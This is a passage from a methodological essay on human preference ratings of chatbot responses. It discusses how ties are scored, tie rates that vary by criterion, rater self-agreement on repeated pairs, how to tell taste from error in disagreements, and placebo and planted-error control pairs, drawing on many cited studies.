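Anyone who counts "both are bad" as a tie will see ties rise even when true tie votes do not. In their own ratings, Chen and colleagues follow a common practice and give each model half a win for a tie or a "both are bad" vote. Suppose a pair of models starts with the average 2024 vote shares, and 14 percentage points of the votes move from decisive to "both are bad", which is about the rise over those months. If the stronger model keeps winning 66.5% of the decisive votes, its average score falls from 60.5% to 58.2%, and the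 models look more evenly matched.

Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a dataset of 128,287 comparisons, scores a tie as 0.5 but "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss. Changing a vote from a tie to "both are bad" would therefore lower both models' scores. Because other scoring rules treat these votes differently, a tie rate or an average score is hard to interpret unless its publisher explains how they count.

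The log used by Chen and colleagues ends on 14 August 2024, when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among its newest models. Bakshi and colleagues use 2025 votes to extend the evidence on similar wording to July 2025, but they don't repeat the test on unchanged pairs. Even if raters can still tell 2024 models apart, they may miss the differences between the much stronger models of late 2026.

### Different questions, different tie rates

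Arena asks visitors one general question, so its logs can't show whether people would tie two responses on accuracy but not on style. In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) had 15 annotators compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. For each pair, an annotator chose A, B or a tie separately on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, and explained each choice in writing. Each pair took 12 minutes on average.

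| Language | Pairs | Relevance | Naturalness | Truthfulness | Safety | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,242 | 52.4% | 46.5% | 85.7% | 96.0% | 13.8% |
| Urdu | 200 | 41.5% | 41.0% | 43.5% | 99.0% | 33.5% |
| Norwegian | 174 | 64.9% | 24.7% | 69.0% | 87.9% | 10.9% |
| Hindi | 200 | 9.5% | 2.5% | 46.0% | 85.5% | 2.0% |
| Yoruba | 200 | 23.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% | 92.5% | 16.5% |
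| Spanish | 86 | 29.1% | 12.8% | 98.8% | 98.8% | 5.8% |
| French | 103 | 4.9% | 95.1% | 89.3% | 99.0% | 4.9% |
| All | 2,205 | 42.7% | 38.4% | 72.4% | 94.6% | 13.8% |

Annotators called a tie on safety for 94.6% of all pairs but on overall quality for only 13.8%. The same person answered both questions about each pair, so the gap comes from the questions.

In most of the safety ties, the two responses were probably equally safe, because the prompts were everyday requests such as how to sew on a button or comfort a friend whose dog has died. Ties on truthfulness are harder to interpret. One prompt asked for the actor Chris Tucker's first film. The annotator rated the two responses equal on relevance, naturalness and safety, but looked up the answer and found that only one named the right film. An annotator who hadn't checked could easily have rated them equal on truthfulness too.

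A vote for the better response overall often doesn't reflect a difference in truthfulness. Annotators picked an overall winner in 86.2% of pairs but a more truthful response in only 27.6%, so in at least 58% of pairs they preferred one response overall but saw no difference in truthfulness. A developer who wants to know which model makes fewer factual errors should ask annotators that directly.

Annotators called a tie on naturalness in 2.5% of Hindi pairs and 95.1% of French pairs, although both sets used translations of the same 20 prompts and responses from the same five models. The models may write more natural French than Hindi, but the French annotators still picked an overall winner 95% of the time, so they saw differences between the responses. The French annotators may have understood "more human-like" differently from the Hindi annotators, or wanted a bigger difference before naming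 a winner on naturalness.

Annotators also differed in which pairs they were willing to judge. The guidelines required them to reject unclear prompts, refusals, and examples that needed specialist knowledge or more than 15 minutes of fact-checking. They kept all 200 pairs in Hindi, Urdu and Yoruba but only 86 of 200 in Spanish. They found a difference in truthfulness in just one of those 86 Spanish pairs, a tie rate of 98.8%. If they rejected the pairs that were hardest to check, they also removed some of the pairs most likely to contain hidden errors.

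Mikhailov and colleagues also had language models judge the pairs. In about 5% of the judgments, the five best-performing models all preferred the same response where the human annotator had called a tie. These cases would be worth checking for differences the annotator missed. But agreement among the models doesn't prove there is a real difference, because they often make the same mistakes, and most of the models in the study favoured longer responses more than people did.

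The English responses came from older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and those in other languages came mostly from newer but still dated models, so these tie rates may not hold for current models. One annotator labelled each pair and a reviewer then checked the work, so the dataset can't show whether another French speaker, or the same annotator a month later, would have marked the same pairs as ties on naturalness.

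## Showing raters the same pair again

An evaluator can test how firm a verdict is by showing the same rater the same two responses on a later day. The rater should not see the first verdict, and enough time or other work should pass for the rater to forget it. The evaluator also swaps the responses from left to right, and records which response the rater chose rather than which side. A rater who always clicks on the left will then choose a different response each time a pair is repeated, instead of looking perfectly consistent.

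Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, in a different session if possible and with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five raters judge 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item, so repeating 5% adds $250 to the $5,000 cost. They also suggest that 15 to 20 repeats are enough to estimate one rater's consistency, which seems optimistic. If a rater's true self-agreement is 70%, the result from 20 repeats could easily fall anywhere between 50% and 90%, so repeats are better for measuring the consistency of a group of raters than for screening individuals.

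### What repeats reveal about an even split

Suppose again that 35% of raters vote for A, 30% call a tie and 35% vote for B. If the responses are equally good, or if nobody notices the error in B, every rater has these chances at each showing. A rater who sees the pair twice then has a 0.35² + 0.30² + 0.35² = 33.5% chance of giving the same verdict both times. Two different raters also have a 33.5% chance of agreeing.

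If the raters form two equal camps, a rater in the camp that prefers A votes for A 60% of the time, for a tie 30% and for B 10%. Raters in either camp repeat their own verdict with probability 0.60² + 0.30² + 0.10² = 46%. Two raters picked at random agree 46% of the time if they come from the same camp and 21% if they come from opposite camps. Both cases are equally likely, so average agreement is 33.5%, and inter-rater agreement does not reveal that the camps exist.

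| Explanation | Same verdict twice | Switch between A and B | Switch to or from a tie | Two raters agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real parity | 33.5% | 24.5% | 42% | 33.5% |
| Two equal camps | 46% | 12% | 42% | 33.5% |
| Unnoticed error in B | 33.5% | 24.5% | 42% | 33.5% |

The gap between the two kinds of agreement measures how much raters differ from one another. Let p(A), p(tie) and p(B) be one rater's chances of giving each verdict. Then, on average:

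self-agreement − inter-rater agreement = Var p(A) + Var p(tie) + Var p(B)

Var is the variance across raters. In the two-camp case, p(A) is either 0.6 or 0.1, so its variance is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variance of p(B) is the same, and p(tie) does not vary. The variances sum to 0.125, which is the 12.5-point difference between 46% and 33.5%.

Raters who differ only in how often they call a tie, and not in taste, also produce a gap. Suppose half the raters call a tie 60% of the time and otherwise pick a side at random, while the other half always pick a side at random. The total is again 35/30/35 and self-agreement is 47%, although nobody has a preference. It is safer to look only at raters who picked a side both times and count how many picked the same response. That share is 76% with two camps and 50% if raters have no preference, however often they call ties. With about 60 raters who each judge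 the pair twice, an evaluator would be able to tell these two cases apart roughly four times in five.

Showing raters the same pair again can therefore reveal differences in taste, but it cannot show whether a tied vote means equal quality or an error that raters missed. Even if the repeated votes reveal two groups with consistent, opposite preferences, both groups may have missed an error in B.

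*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, defines "occasion noise" as the part of a judgment that changes when the same person sees the same case again. It corresponds to ε in the model of a vote. The book separates occasion noise from a judge's lasting personal reactions to particular cases, which correspond roughly to t. It counts both as noise, because a defendant's sentence should not depend on which judge is sitting. For chatbots, however, a rater's lasting personal reaction may be a preference worth serving.

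### How often people repeat a choice between chatbot responses

Direct evidence is scarce. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, note that existing benchmarks lack data on how often their human raters agree with themselves. An exception is *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember personal details about their users. Participants compared two responses to a question from their own ChatGPT history, one that used facts about them and one that did not. They could call either response "much better" or "slightly better", or choose "about the same".

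Ten people came back three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0%. They did so in 73.9% (34 of 46) of the comparisons where they had first answered "much better" and 58.6% (17 of 29) of those where they had answered "slightly better".

We can use this to estimate roughly how firm the preferences were. Suppose there are only two options, and a rater picks the response they generally favour with probability p at each showing. The rater makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1−p)². Setting this to 0.68 gives p = 0.8, so raters would pick their favourite four times out of five. In the model of a vote without ties, the steady part of the impression would be about 0.84σ.

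This assumes that p is the same for every rater and every pair. Raters would also repeat their choice 68% of the time if they had fixed preferences on 36% of pairs and flipped a coin on the other 64%. Then nearly two thirds of the votes would carry no information, whereas with a shared p of 0.8 every vote carries some. A third showing would not distinguish the two cases, because raters would make three matching choices 52% of the time in both. A fourth showing would begin to distinguish them, because raters would split their choices two and two in 15% of cases with a shared p and in 24% with the mixture.

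With 75 repeats, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 78%, which puts p between 0.68 and 0.87. The uncertainty is actually larger, because the repeats came from only ten people. The 15-point difference between "much" and "slightly" has a margin of error of about 22 points, so it could be due to chance. The researchers still relied on it when they decided to test their prediction model only on "much better" votes.

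The "about the same" option further complicates the calculation. All 75 first verdicts favoured one response. The researchers counted a match only if the rater preferred that response again, so a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch, as did a switch to the other response. In the full dataset, 148 of 821 verdicts (18%) were "about the same". If the repeats had a similar share, about 14 of the 24 mismatches were switches to "about the same" and about ten were reversals. Among raters who took a side both times, p would then be about 0.9.

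None of the first verdicts was a tie, so the results do not show how often people repeat a tie. The results may also overstate consistency on ordinary pairs, because the researchers had a language model select the pairs with the largest relevant differences. The paper does not mention swapping left and right on the repeat, so a habit of favouring one side could explain some of the agreement.

The researchers' model correctly predicted 72.8% of the "much better" votes, which they describe as approaching the raters' 73.9% self-agreement. But a model's accuracy can exceed self-agreement, because self-agreement compares two noisy votes, while a prediction is compared with only one. By the formula above, self-agreement of 73.9% implies a p of about 0.85, so a model that always predicted each rater's favourite would be right about 85% of the time.

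### Repeats in other kinds of judgment

Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot responses were, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each person saw three pairs again with the sides swapped, at least 12 items after the first showing. Of the 24 repeats, 16 got the same rating for overall similarity, 18 for similarity of form and 19 for similarity of meaning. No rating changed by more than one point. Different raters came within one point of each other in 78–84% of comparisons, so people agreed with themselves more than with one another. But each pair was repeated within the same round of about 40 items, so people may have remembered some of their answers. People may also judge similarity more consistently than they choose which response they prefer.

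In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had sixteen people label 50 short texts in each of four tasks, then label them all again two weeks later. The researchers chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, so agreement would probably be higher on a random sample.

| Task | Two raters agree | Same rater agrees after two weeks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 points |
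| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 points |
| Does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 points |
| Does an expression refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 points |
| All tasks | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 points |

People changed about a quarter of their labels when they saw the same pairs again. Everyone's self-agreement fell between 67.5% and 81.5%, so the changes did not come from just a few careless participants. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran had earlier found 74.5% self-agreement in hate-speech labels over a similar interval.

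*An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) explains why self-agreement is especially useful on matters of opinion. People need not agree on the best flavour of ice cream, but each person should give the same answer twice. The gap in the table was widest for whether one sentence follows from another, which is supposed to have a right answer, although by this reasoning it should have been widest for offence and sentiment. Steady disagreement can evidently come not only from taste but also from different readings of the instructions or from mistakes that people repeat.

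Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to use self-agreement and inter-rater agreement to diagnose individual texts. High self-agreement with low inter-rater agreement would indicate differing perspectives, while low agreement of both kinds would indicate an ambiguous or difficult text, or careless labelling. To test this, two postdoctoral researchers labelled texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their labels did not predict either kind of agreement, but they were a poor test because the two researchers often disagreed with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47). The idea may be sound for groups of items, but there is little evidence that it can diagnose a single text.

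### Memory, changing standards and repeated mistakes

Raters who remember their first answer and repeat it inflate self-agreement. In the 35/30/35 example, suppose the responses are equally good but 19% of raters remember and repeat their answer. Self-agreement rises to 0.19 + 0.81 × 33.5% = 46%, the same figure two camps would produce.

Many researchers have repeated items so soon that raters may remember their first answers. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers and found only 56 that reported self-agreement. Fifteen of those gave too little information to work out the interval between ratings, and most of the others repeated items within a single session. The two papers that compared different intervals both found that raters were less consistent after longer ones. One covered intervals from a few minutes to a few days, and the other from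 a week to a month.

Fading memory would cause such a decline, but so would a change in raters' standards. Chen and colleagues found that returning Arena voters became harder to please, which suggests that standards change over months. An evaluator can look for a shared change in standards by comparing the vote totals from the two sessions. If the votes go from 35/30/35 to 25/50/25, raters have probably become more cautious about naming a winner, since noise alone would leave the totals roughly unchanged. However, changes in opposite directions would cancel out and look like noise. A gap of one to two weeks, which Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for the most thorough checks, seems a reasonable compromise.

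A longer wait does not help if the rater makes the same mistake or misreads the question in the same way both times. A rater who believes a false claim will prefer the response that repeats it, and will still prefer that response two weeks later.

AI judges can be consistent without being very accurate. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the language model GPT-5.2 chose the same response in both left–right orders for 77.7% of pairs. On those pairs it matched the user's own choice only 60.2% of the time, while always picking the more popular type of response would have scored 51.8%. Haldar and Hockenmaier switched off the random element in three AI judges, which makes a judge give the same answer every time. This did not make Llama 3.1 more accurate at judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. It scored 58.4%, compared with an average of 59.1% with the random element on and 50%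 for guessing.

### Similar prompts are not exact repeats

Ghafouri and colleagues also looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful prompts are. The researchers used software to find similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called two ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. By this measure, 19.9% of 683 comparisons in PRISM and 35.7% of 673 in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

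Neither figure is a test–retest rate. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent comparisons involved identical prompts, but only 65 also had practically identical responses. In the rest, people were rating different text and may have had good reason to change their score. An appendix also gives a rate of 54.9% for PRISM at the same similarity cutoff, without explaining why it is so much higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where a person gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person rated the same friendly greeting 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers sort these cases into four types, from having no opinion to having a real preference. The cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because they were selected for their differing scores.

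The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and four of these pairs differ in ways that ought to affect the score. In one pair, the first prompt asks how a school records grades, and the second asks what personal details it keeps on its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 comparisons that counted as inconsistent, the rater gave the higher score to the prompt that the researchers considered more harmful.

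The other three pairs make the same request in different words, so they are a fairer test. In 281 comparisons, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person scored two versions of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and 0. Without exact repeats, it is hard to know how much of the difference between scores came from the wording and how much was occasion noise.

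Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. For this analysis, they measured inconsistency as the spread of a rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy or self-harm, relative to the spread in a random selection of that rater's scores. A rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones on the same theme can therefore count as inconsistent.

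The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. The measure itself could partly explain this, because a person who scores every prompt on a theme near 100 has almost no spread and so counts as consistent. The researchers also simulated panels of five raters. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half, instead of from everyone, changed the majority verdict for 17 prompts, while drawing only from the less consistent half changed it for 11. We would need to compare these changes with the effect of removing half the raters at random to know how much of them is due to inconsistency.

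## Telling taste from error when raters disagree

Repeated votes can show that some raters firmly prefer response A and others firmly prefer B. The two groups may have different tastes, or one group may be wrong about a fact. To find out which, a developer can ask many raters to judge the same pair, collect a reason with each vote, and check whether the reasons are true. Separate votes on criteria such as accuracy and style also help.

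### One split vote, two kinds of reason

Suppose a prompt asks why London is hotter in July than in January. Response A explains in two sentences that the northern half of the Earth tilts toward the Sun in July, so the Sun climbs higher and the days are longer. Response B gives the same explanation at greater length and adds that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July. Ten raters, instructed to put accuracy first, split five to five.

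The five raters who chose A write that it is shorter, and the five who chose B write that A leaves out the distance to the Sun. Both are true, but the votes for A express a preference for brevity, while the votes for B rest on a false belief about that distance, since the Earth is farthest from the Sun in early July.

The raters who chose A picked the more accurate response, but nothing they wrote suggests they noticed B's error. They might have chosen B if it had been the shorter one. The developer could tell all ten raters the correct fact and let them vote again. If four of the five B voters switch, the vote becomes nine to one, which means the original split came mostly from a mistake. The developer could also delete the false sentence from B and show the pair to new raters. Both responses would then be accurate, so any remaining split would more likely reflect taste in length.

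### Why raters disagreed in two datasets

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They counted a pair as diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref, 39% of pairs diverged, and in HelpSteer2, 24% did. Raters strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

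These shares depend on how many people judge each pair. If 80% of all raters would choose A, MultiPref's four raters per pair will still disagree 59% of the time and split two–two 15% of the time. With 25 raters, A would get 15 or fewer votes less than 2% of the time, so a close result is much better evidence that opinion is divided.

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected many votes on each of 500 pairs of responses. The prompts came from INFINITY-CHAT, the paper's collection of open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. Raters often disagreed, and on some pairs the votes were spread almost evenly across all the options. Different responses to a prompt often had similar average quality ratings even though individual raters had different favourites. This is good evidence that tastes differ on open-ended requests. But the prompts were chosen because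 they had no single right answer, so the results are little help in estimating how often raters split because some of them made a mistake.

Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements into ten causes. They developed the categories on 100 diverging pairs from each dataset, and three of the researchers then labelled 50 more from each, with moderate agreement (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58). The last column of the table classes each cause as taste, unclear task or error, and is not part of their taxonomy.

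| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 | Taste, unclear task or error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% | Unclear task |
| Length | 38% | 44% | Taste, unless the prompt sets a limit |
| Format | 20% | 32% | Taste, unless the prompt sets a format |
| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% | Taste |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% | Unclear task if the reader's level is unknown, otherwise taste |
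| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% | Taste (values), or unclear task if the guidelines give no rule |
| Claimed inability to answer | 4% | 4% | Error if an answer was possible |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% | Taste (values), or unclear task if the guidelines give no rule |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% | Taste, or unclear task if the guidelines give no rule |
| False claims, garbled text and other errors | 14% | 24% | Error |

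In one pair listed under claimed inability, the prompt was "Three x 9 minus s3v3n" with some stray punctuation. According to one response, nobody could evaluate the expression, although the answer is plainly 20. A rater who preferred that response for its caution would be wrong.

The percentages add up to about 160 in each dataset, so many pairs have more than one cause. A pair listed under length may also contain an error, as in the London example. The error row covers errors in the responses. Raters can split over such an error because some miss it, and so fail to discriminate, or because some notice it but think it unimportant.

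Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' errors. That seems right for the disagreements they could explain, but their method probably undercounts mistakes. If the researchers overlooked an error themselves, they would have attributed the disagreement to something visible, such as length. They also studied only pairs on which raters disagreed, which leaves out any error that every rater missed in the same way. The evidence dates from 2024, and errors in newer models' responses may be harder to spot.

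*Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) identifies another cause of disagreement, which it calls impossibility. This occurs when the material does not contain enough information to settle the answer. For example, raters may have to judge a summary without seeing the original document. Retraining them would not help. The paper cites evidence that managers often treat all low agreement as annotator error, although widespread disagreement more likely means the task is ambiguous or impossible.

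### When raters answer different questions

Ghafouri and colleagues sort annotators' answers into four types by how much each answer reveals about what the annotator values. The last column shows how they classified the 44 inconsistent cases from PRISM.

| Type | What lies behind the answer | What to do with it | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the rater answers because the task demands it | Exclude it or give it less weight | 25 |
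| Constructed preference | A preference formed on the spot from whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret with caution | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task, such as confusion or careless reading | Fix the task or screen the raters | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real taste or value, though perhaps not a settled one | Use it for training and allow for differences between people | 1 |

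Genuine preferences are rare here because the researchers started from inconsistent scores. They also separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences by subject matter. They call inconsistent scores for a greeting a non-attitude, because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. When one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 and then 54, the researchers called this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive. Their finding that all inconsistencies on generic content were non-attitudes therefore follows largely from how they define non-attitudes.

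A firmly held false belief does not fit well into any of the four types. It produces consistent votes, as a preference does, but it is a mistake.

Raters who understand "helpful" differently also vote consistently over time. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job. Response A explains how to claim benefits, and response B offers sympathy. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean practical chooses A, and one who takes it to mean comforting chooses B. Each will make the same choice a month later because their understanding of the word hasn't changed. Yet they may well agree that A is more practical and B more comforting, in which case they don't disagree about the quality of either response.

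A developer can tell taste from error by asking raters to vote on each quality separately. If raters agree on which response is more practical and which is more comforting but split on the overall vote, they weigh the two qualities differently. The developer can tell raters which quality counts more or leave the choice to each user. If raters split on accuracy, the developer should look for a factual error in the responses or a false belief among the raters.

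*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) had seven students compare 60 pairs of short stories, voting separately on five qualities, such as empathy and narrative complexity, and then giving an overall preference. They could not call a tie. Written reasons were optional, and the students gave only 112 across 420 comparisons. A developer who wants to explain every split should require them.

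### When two raters call the same tie

For *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026), three of the researchers and an outside annotator compared pairs of mathematical proofs written by AI models. They judged which proof was more verbose, computationally demanding, conceptually complex, insightful and elegant, and could call a tie on any criterion. When two people judged the same pair, the researchers scored their agreement as 100% if they gave the same verdict, 50% if only one called a tie, and 0% if they preferred opposite proofs.

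Average agreement was between 81% and 85% on every criterion except verbosity, where it was 58%. Two people who called ties 30% of the time and otherwise guessed would score 54.5%. The annotators explained that the proofs were often wordy in different places, so the verdict depended on which passages they noticed. Asking about one criterion at a time therefore helps only if the criterion is clear. For the benchmark, Petrov and colleagues replaced the general impression of wordiness with a measure of how much text a model could remove without changing the argument.

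The annotators often called ties on the same criterion independently. In one example, two proofs about an 11-sided polygon used the same steps to reach the same equation, but one was 491 words long and the other 987. Both annotators called the longer proof more verbose and marked ties on the other four criteria. Petrov and colleagues conclude that ties mostly indicate closeness, not indecision. Their conclusion is convincing in this example because anyone can check that the proofs match, and the annotators did notice the difference in length.

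Matching ties are weaker evidence when nobody has compared the arguments. If two annotators each call ties at random on 30% of pairs, both will call a tie on about 9% of pairs. A clearly higher rate suggests that something about the pairs leads both to call ties. The responses might be equally good, or both annotators might lack the knowledge to see how they differ. A high agreement score doesn't separate these cases either. If the score gives half credit when only one person calls a tie, two people who call ties at random 80% of the time and otherwise pick a response at random would score 82%.

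The three researchers knew one another and had discussed the project, so they may have overlooked the same things. The outside annotator agreed with them on computation and complexity about as often as they agreed with each other, but less often on elegance (73% compared with 89%). This comparison used only 22 pairs. Hidden mistakes are less of a concern than usual because the benchmark compares only proofs that passed a correctness check, which was right for 93.5% of a test sample.

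On one pair of proofs, both annotators called a tie on a criterion where an AI judge named a winner. Petrov and colleagues suggest that people may have more trouble than automated judges making fine distinctions between similar proofs. If so, annotators sometimes agree on a tie because they both missed the same difference. But a judge that rarely calls ties will also name winners among equally good proofs. The developer should ask the judge what difference it found and check whether the proofs differ in that way.

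### Letting raters reconsider their reasons

Raters can help sort their own disagreements. In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither, and wrote a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged all 1,933 reasons for the 500 items, including their own, without seeing who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

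In one item, the first sentence gave a newspaper price that "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second put it at up to $5. One annotator called this a contradiction because the text gave a price in cents. That annotator later rejected that reason, although two of the other three accepted it. All four accepted that the text gives only a lowest price and leaves the highest open.

Annotators stood by 89% of their reasons, but 188 of the 500 items contained at least one error by the researchers' definition. Agreement, measured on a scale similar to kappa, rose from 0.35 to 0.50 when the researchers kept only labels that annotators still accepted after reviewing their own work. It reached 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons most of the other annotators accepted. The 0.69 figure is harder to interpret, because removing unpopular labels raises agreement even if those labels are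 reasonable. Much of the disagreement remained after the self-review, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

This method depends on people admitting their mistakes. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the data and found that the tendency to reject one's own reasons varied greatly between annotators but hardly at all between items. There were only four annotators, but the result suggests a danger, because if a rater never admits a mistake, all of that rater's errors will look like taste.

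Having other people judge the reasons is a useful check, provided that they don't accept whatever they read. *Is the Top Still Spinning?* (2025), a study of how people judge summaries of stories, included three explanations that made no sense. Annotators rejected them in five of six cases, which is encouraging, but six cases are far too few to measure how careful the annotators were.

Some disagreements disappear when raters can accept more than one answer. For *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments, annotators reviewed their disagreements and could mark different answers as equally correct. At first, they gave identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and accepted compatible answers, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Reasons for preferring different chatbot responses can also be compatible, as when one response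 is shorter and the other more thorough.

Developers can also allow for this when they collect the votes. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) compares forcing raters to choose one rating with letting them select every rating they find reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, a rater could accept both "A is better" and "B is better". If most raters accept both, a five–five split in forced choices does not mean that two groups hold firm, opposing views.

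### Reasons made up after the choice

People may not know why they chose a response, and may make up a reason when asked. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with 50 people who each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, Wu asked participants to explain their choice but showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants did not report the swap in 91% of these 200 trials.

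One participant had chosen a response that linked Lucifer's name to the planet Venus. When the page showed the other response instead, the participant praised it as specific and accurate and cited a claim that the original choice did not contain. But some participants gave reasons that matched their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the swaps, if only in a questionnaire afterwards. Participants also had to rely on memory, because they could no longer see the two responses side by side.

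Wu's results are good grounds for not assuming that a rater's stated reason caused their vote. But a false reason is still useful evidence that the rater is mistaken about a fact. Someone who defends response B by writing that the Earth is closer to the Sun in July has accepted a false claim, even if they chose B because it was longer. To find out whether the belief affected the vote, the developer has to correct it and ask the rater to vote again.

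A rater's stated taste needs more support, because "it is shorter" is true of response A whether or not length influenced the rater. The developer can check whether the same rater chooses shorter responses in other pairs, or show them two versions of a response that differ only in length. Chen and colleagues found that people who had asked for shorter answers gave length less weight, which suggests that stated tastes have some connection with choices.

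Asking raters for a reason while both responses are still visible should make them rely less on memory. Wu also suggests asking them to state their criteria before they choose. Even then, a rater who doesn't mention an error may have noticed it and thought it unimportant. A direct question after the vote, such as whether the claim about the Sun is correct, can settle whether the rater noticed the error.

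### What raters read before voting

de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, recorded what raters read, which does not depend on how they explain their votes. They blurred the text so that people had to move a mouse over the words to reveal them. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs.

People reread part of the text in 54% of trials, most often the response they eventually chose. Raters who agreed with each other reread more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often, even though this is also a form of rereading. Both links are statistically clear with about 3,000 readings, but they are weak, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.06.

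de Langis and colleagues interpret going back and forth as a sign of indecision. A rater might hesitate because the responses are equally good, because one is clearer and the other more detailed, or because a factual claim is hard to judge. The movement alone cannot separate these explanations, but it can help a developer choose which raters to ask for a fuller reason.

Records of skipped text are more useful for finding missed errors. Raters often skipped the ends of responses, especially of the response they rejected. Those who agreed and those who disagreed read about the same share of the words (58% and 57%), so agreement doesn't show that people read to the end. A rater who never uncovered the last paragraph can't have judged an error in it to be unimportant. Even raters who uncovered the paragraph may still have missed the error.

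## Control pairs: identical responses and planted errors

Records of what raters read can show that a rater skipped the paragraph with an error in it, but only if the evaluator already knows the error is there. An evaluator can construct pairs with a known correct verdict and mix them unannounced with the ordinary ones. In an identical pair, both responses are the same, so raters have no reason to prefer either. A planted-error pair contains two copies of a response, one with an error added, so the copy without the error is better. A rater who calls a planted-error pair a tie either missed the error or thought it unimportant.

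### False preferences in taste tests

Researchers who test food and drink have long used identical pairs, which they call placebo pairs. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, gave 96 American and 192 Japanese consumers six pairs of grapefruit juices. Three of the pairs contained the same juice twice. People could answer "no preference", but the Americans did so for only 24% of the identical pairs and the Japanese for 9%. The researchers found no clear tendency to choose the first juice, so a habit of favouring one position doesn't explain the result.

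In the threshold model, these shares correspond to a tie threshold τ of 0.31σ for the Americans and 0.11σ for the Japanese, so an evaluator can't use one group of raters' tie rate as a baseline for another group.

Noise is only part of the explanation. A person who is asked which of two juices is better may assume there is a difference to find. Sensory scientists call such cues the hidden demand characteristics of a test. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008) found that a majority of consumers reported false preferences between identical potato chips, orange juices or cookies. Asking people to rate how much they liked each sample produced slightly fewer false preferences than asking which one they preferred. A six-point scale produced the fewest, simply because it had fewer categories, so two ratings of the same cookie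 were more likely to match. A coarser scale should also produce more ties when researchers subtract one chatbot score from another, as they did for HelpSteer2.

Instructions can make a bigger difference. Some researchers keep only the consumers who report no preference on the placebo pair. According to Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014), in *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, this tends to leave about 20–35% of the sample. With unusual instructions and questions designed to reverse the usual expectation, 80–90% remained. Many false preferences seem to come from what people think they are expected to answer. An interface for rating chatbots could reduce them by telling raters that some pairs are identical.

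*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes removing people whose votes on placebo pairs show that they avoid the "no preference" option. This is risky when the purpose is to interpret ties, because the remaining raters will have high thresholds for stating a preference and will also call more ties on ordinary pairs. One identical pair is also a poor test of an individual. If every rater calls a tie on 24% of identical pairs, about a quarter will pass by luck.

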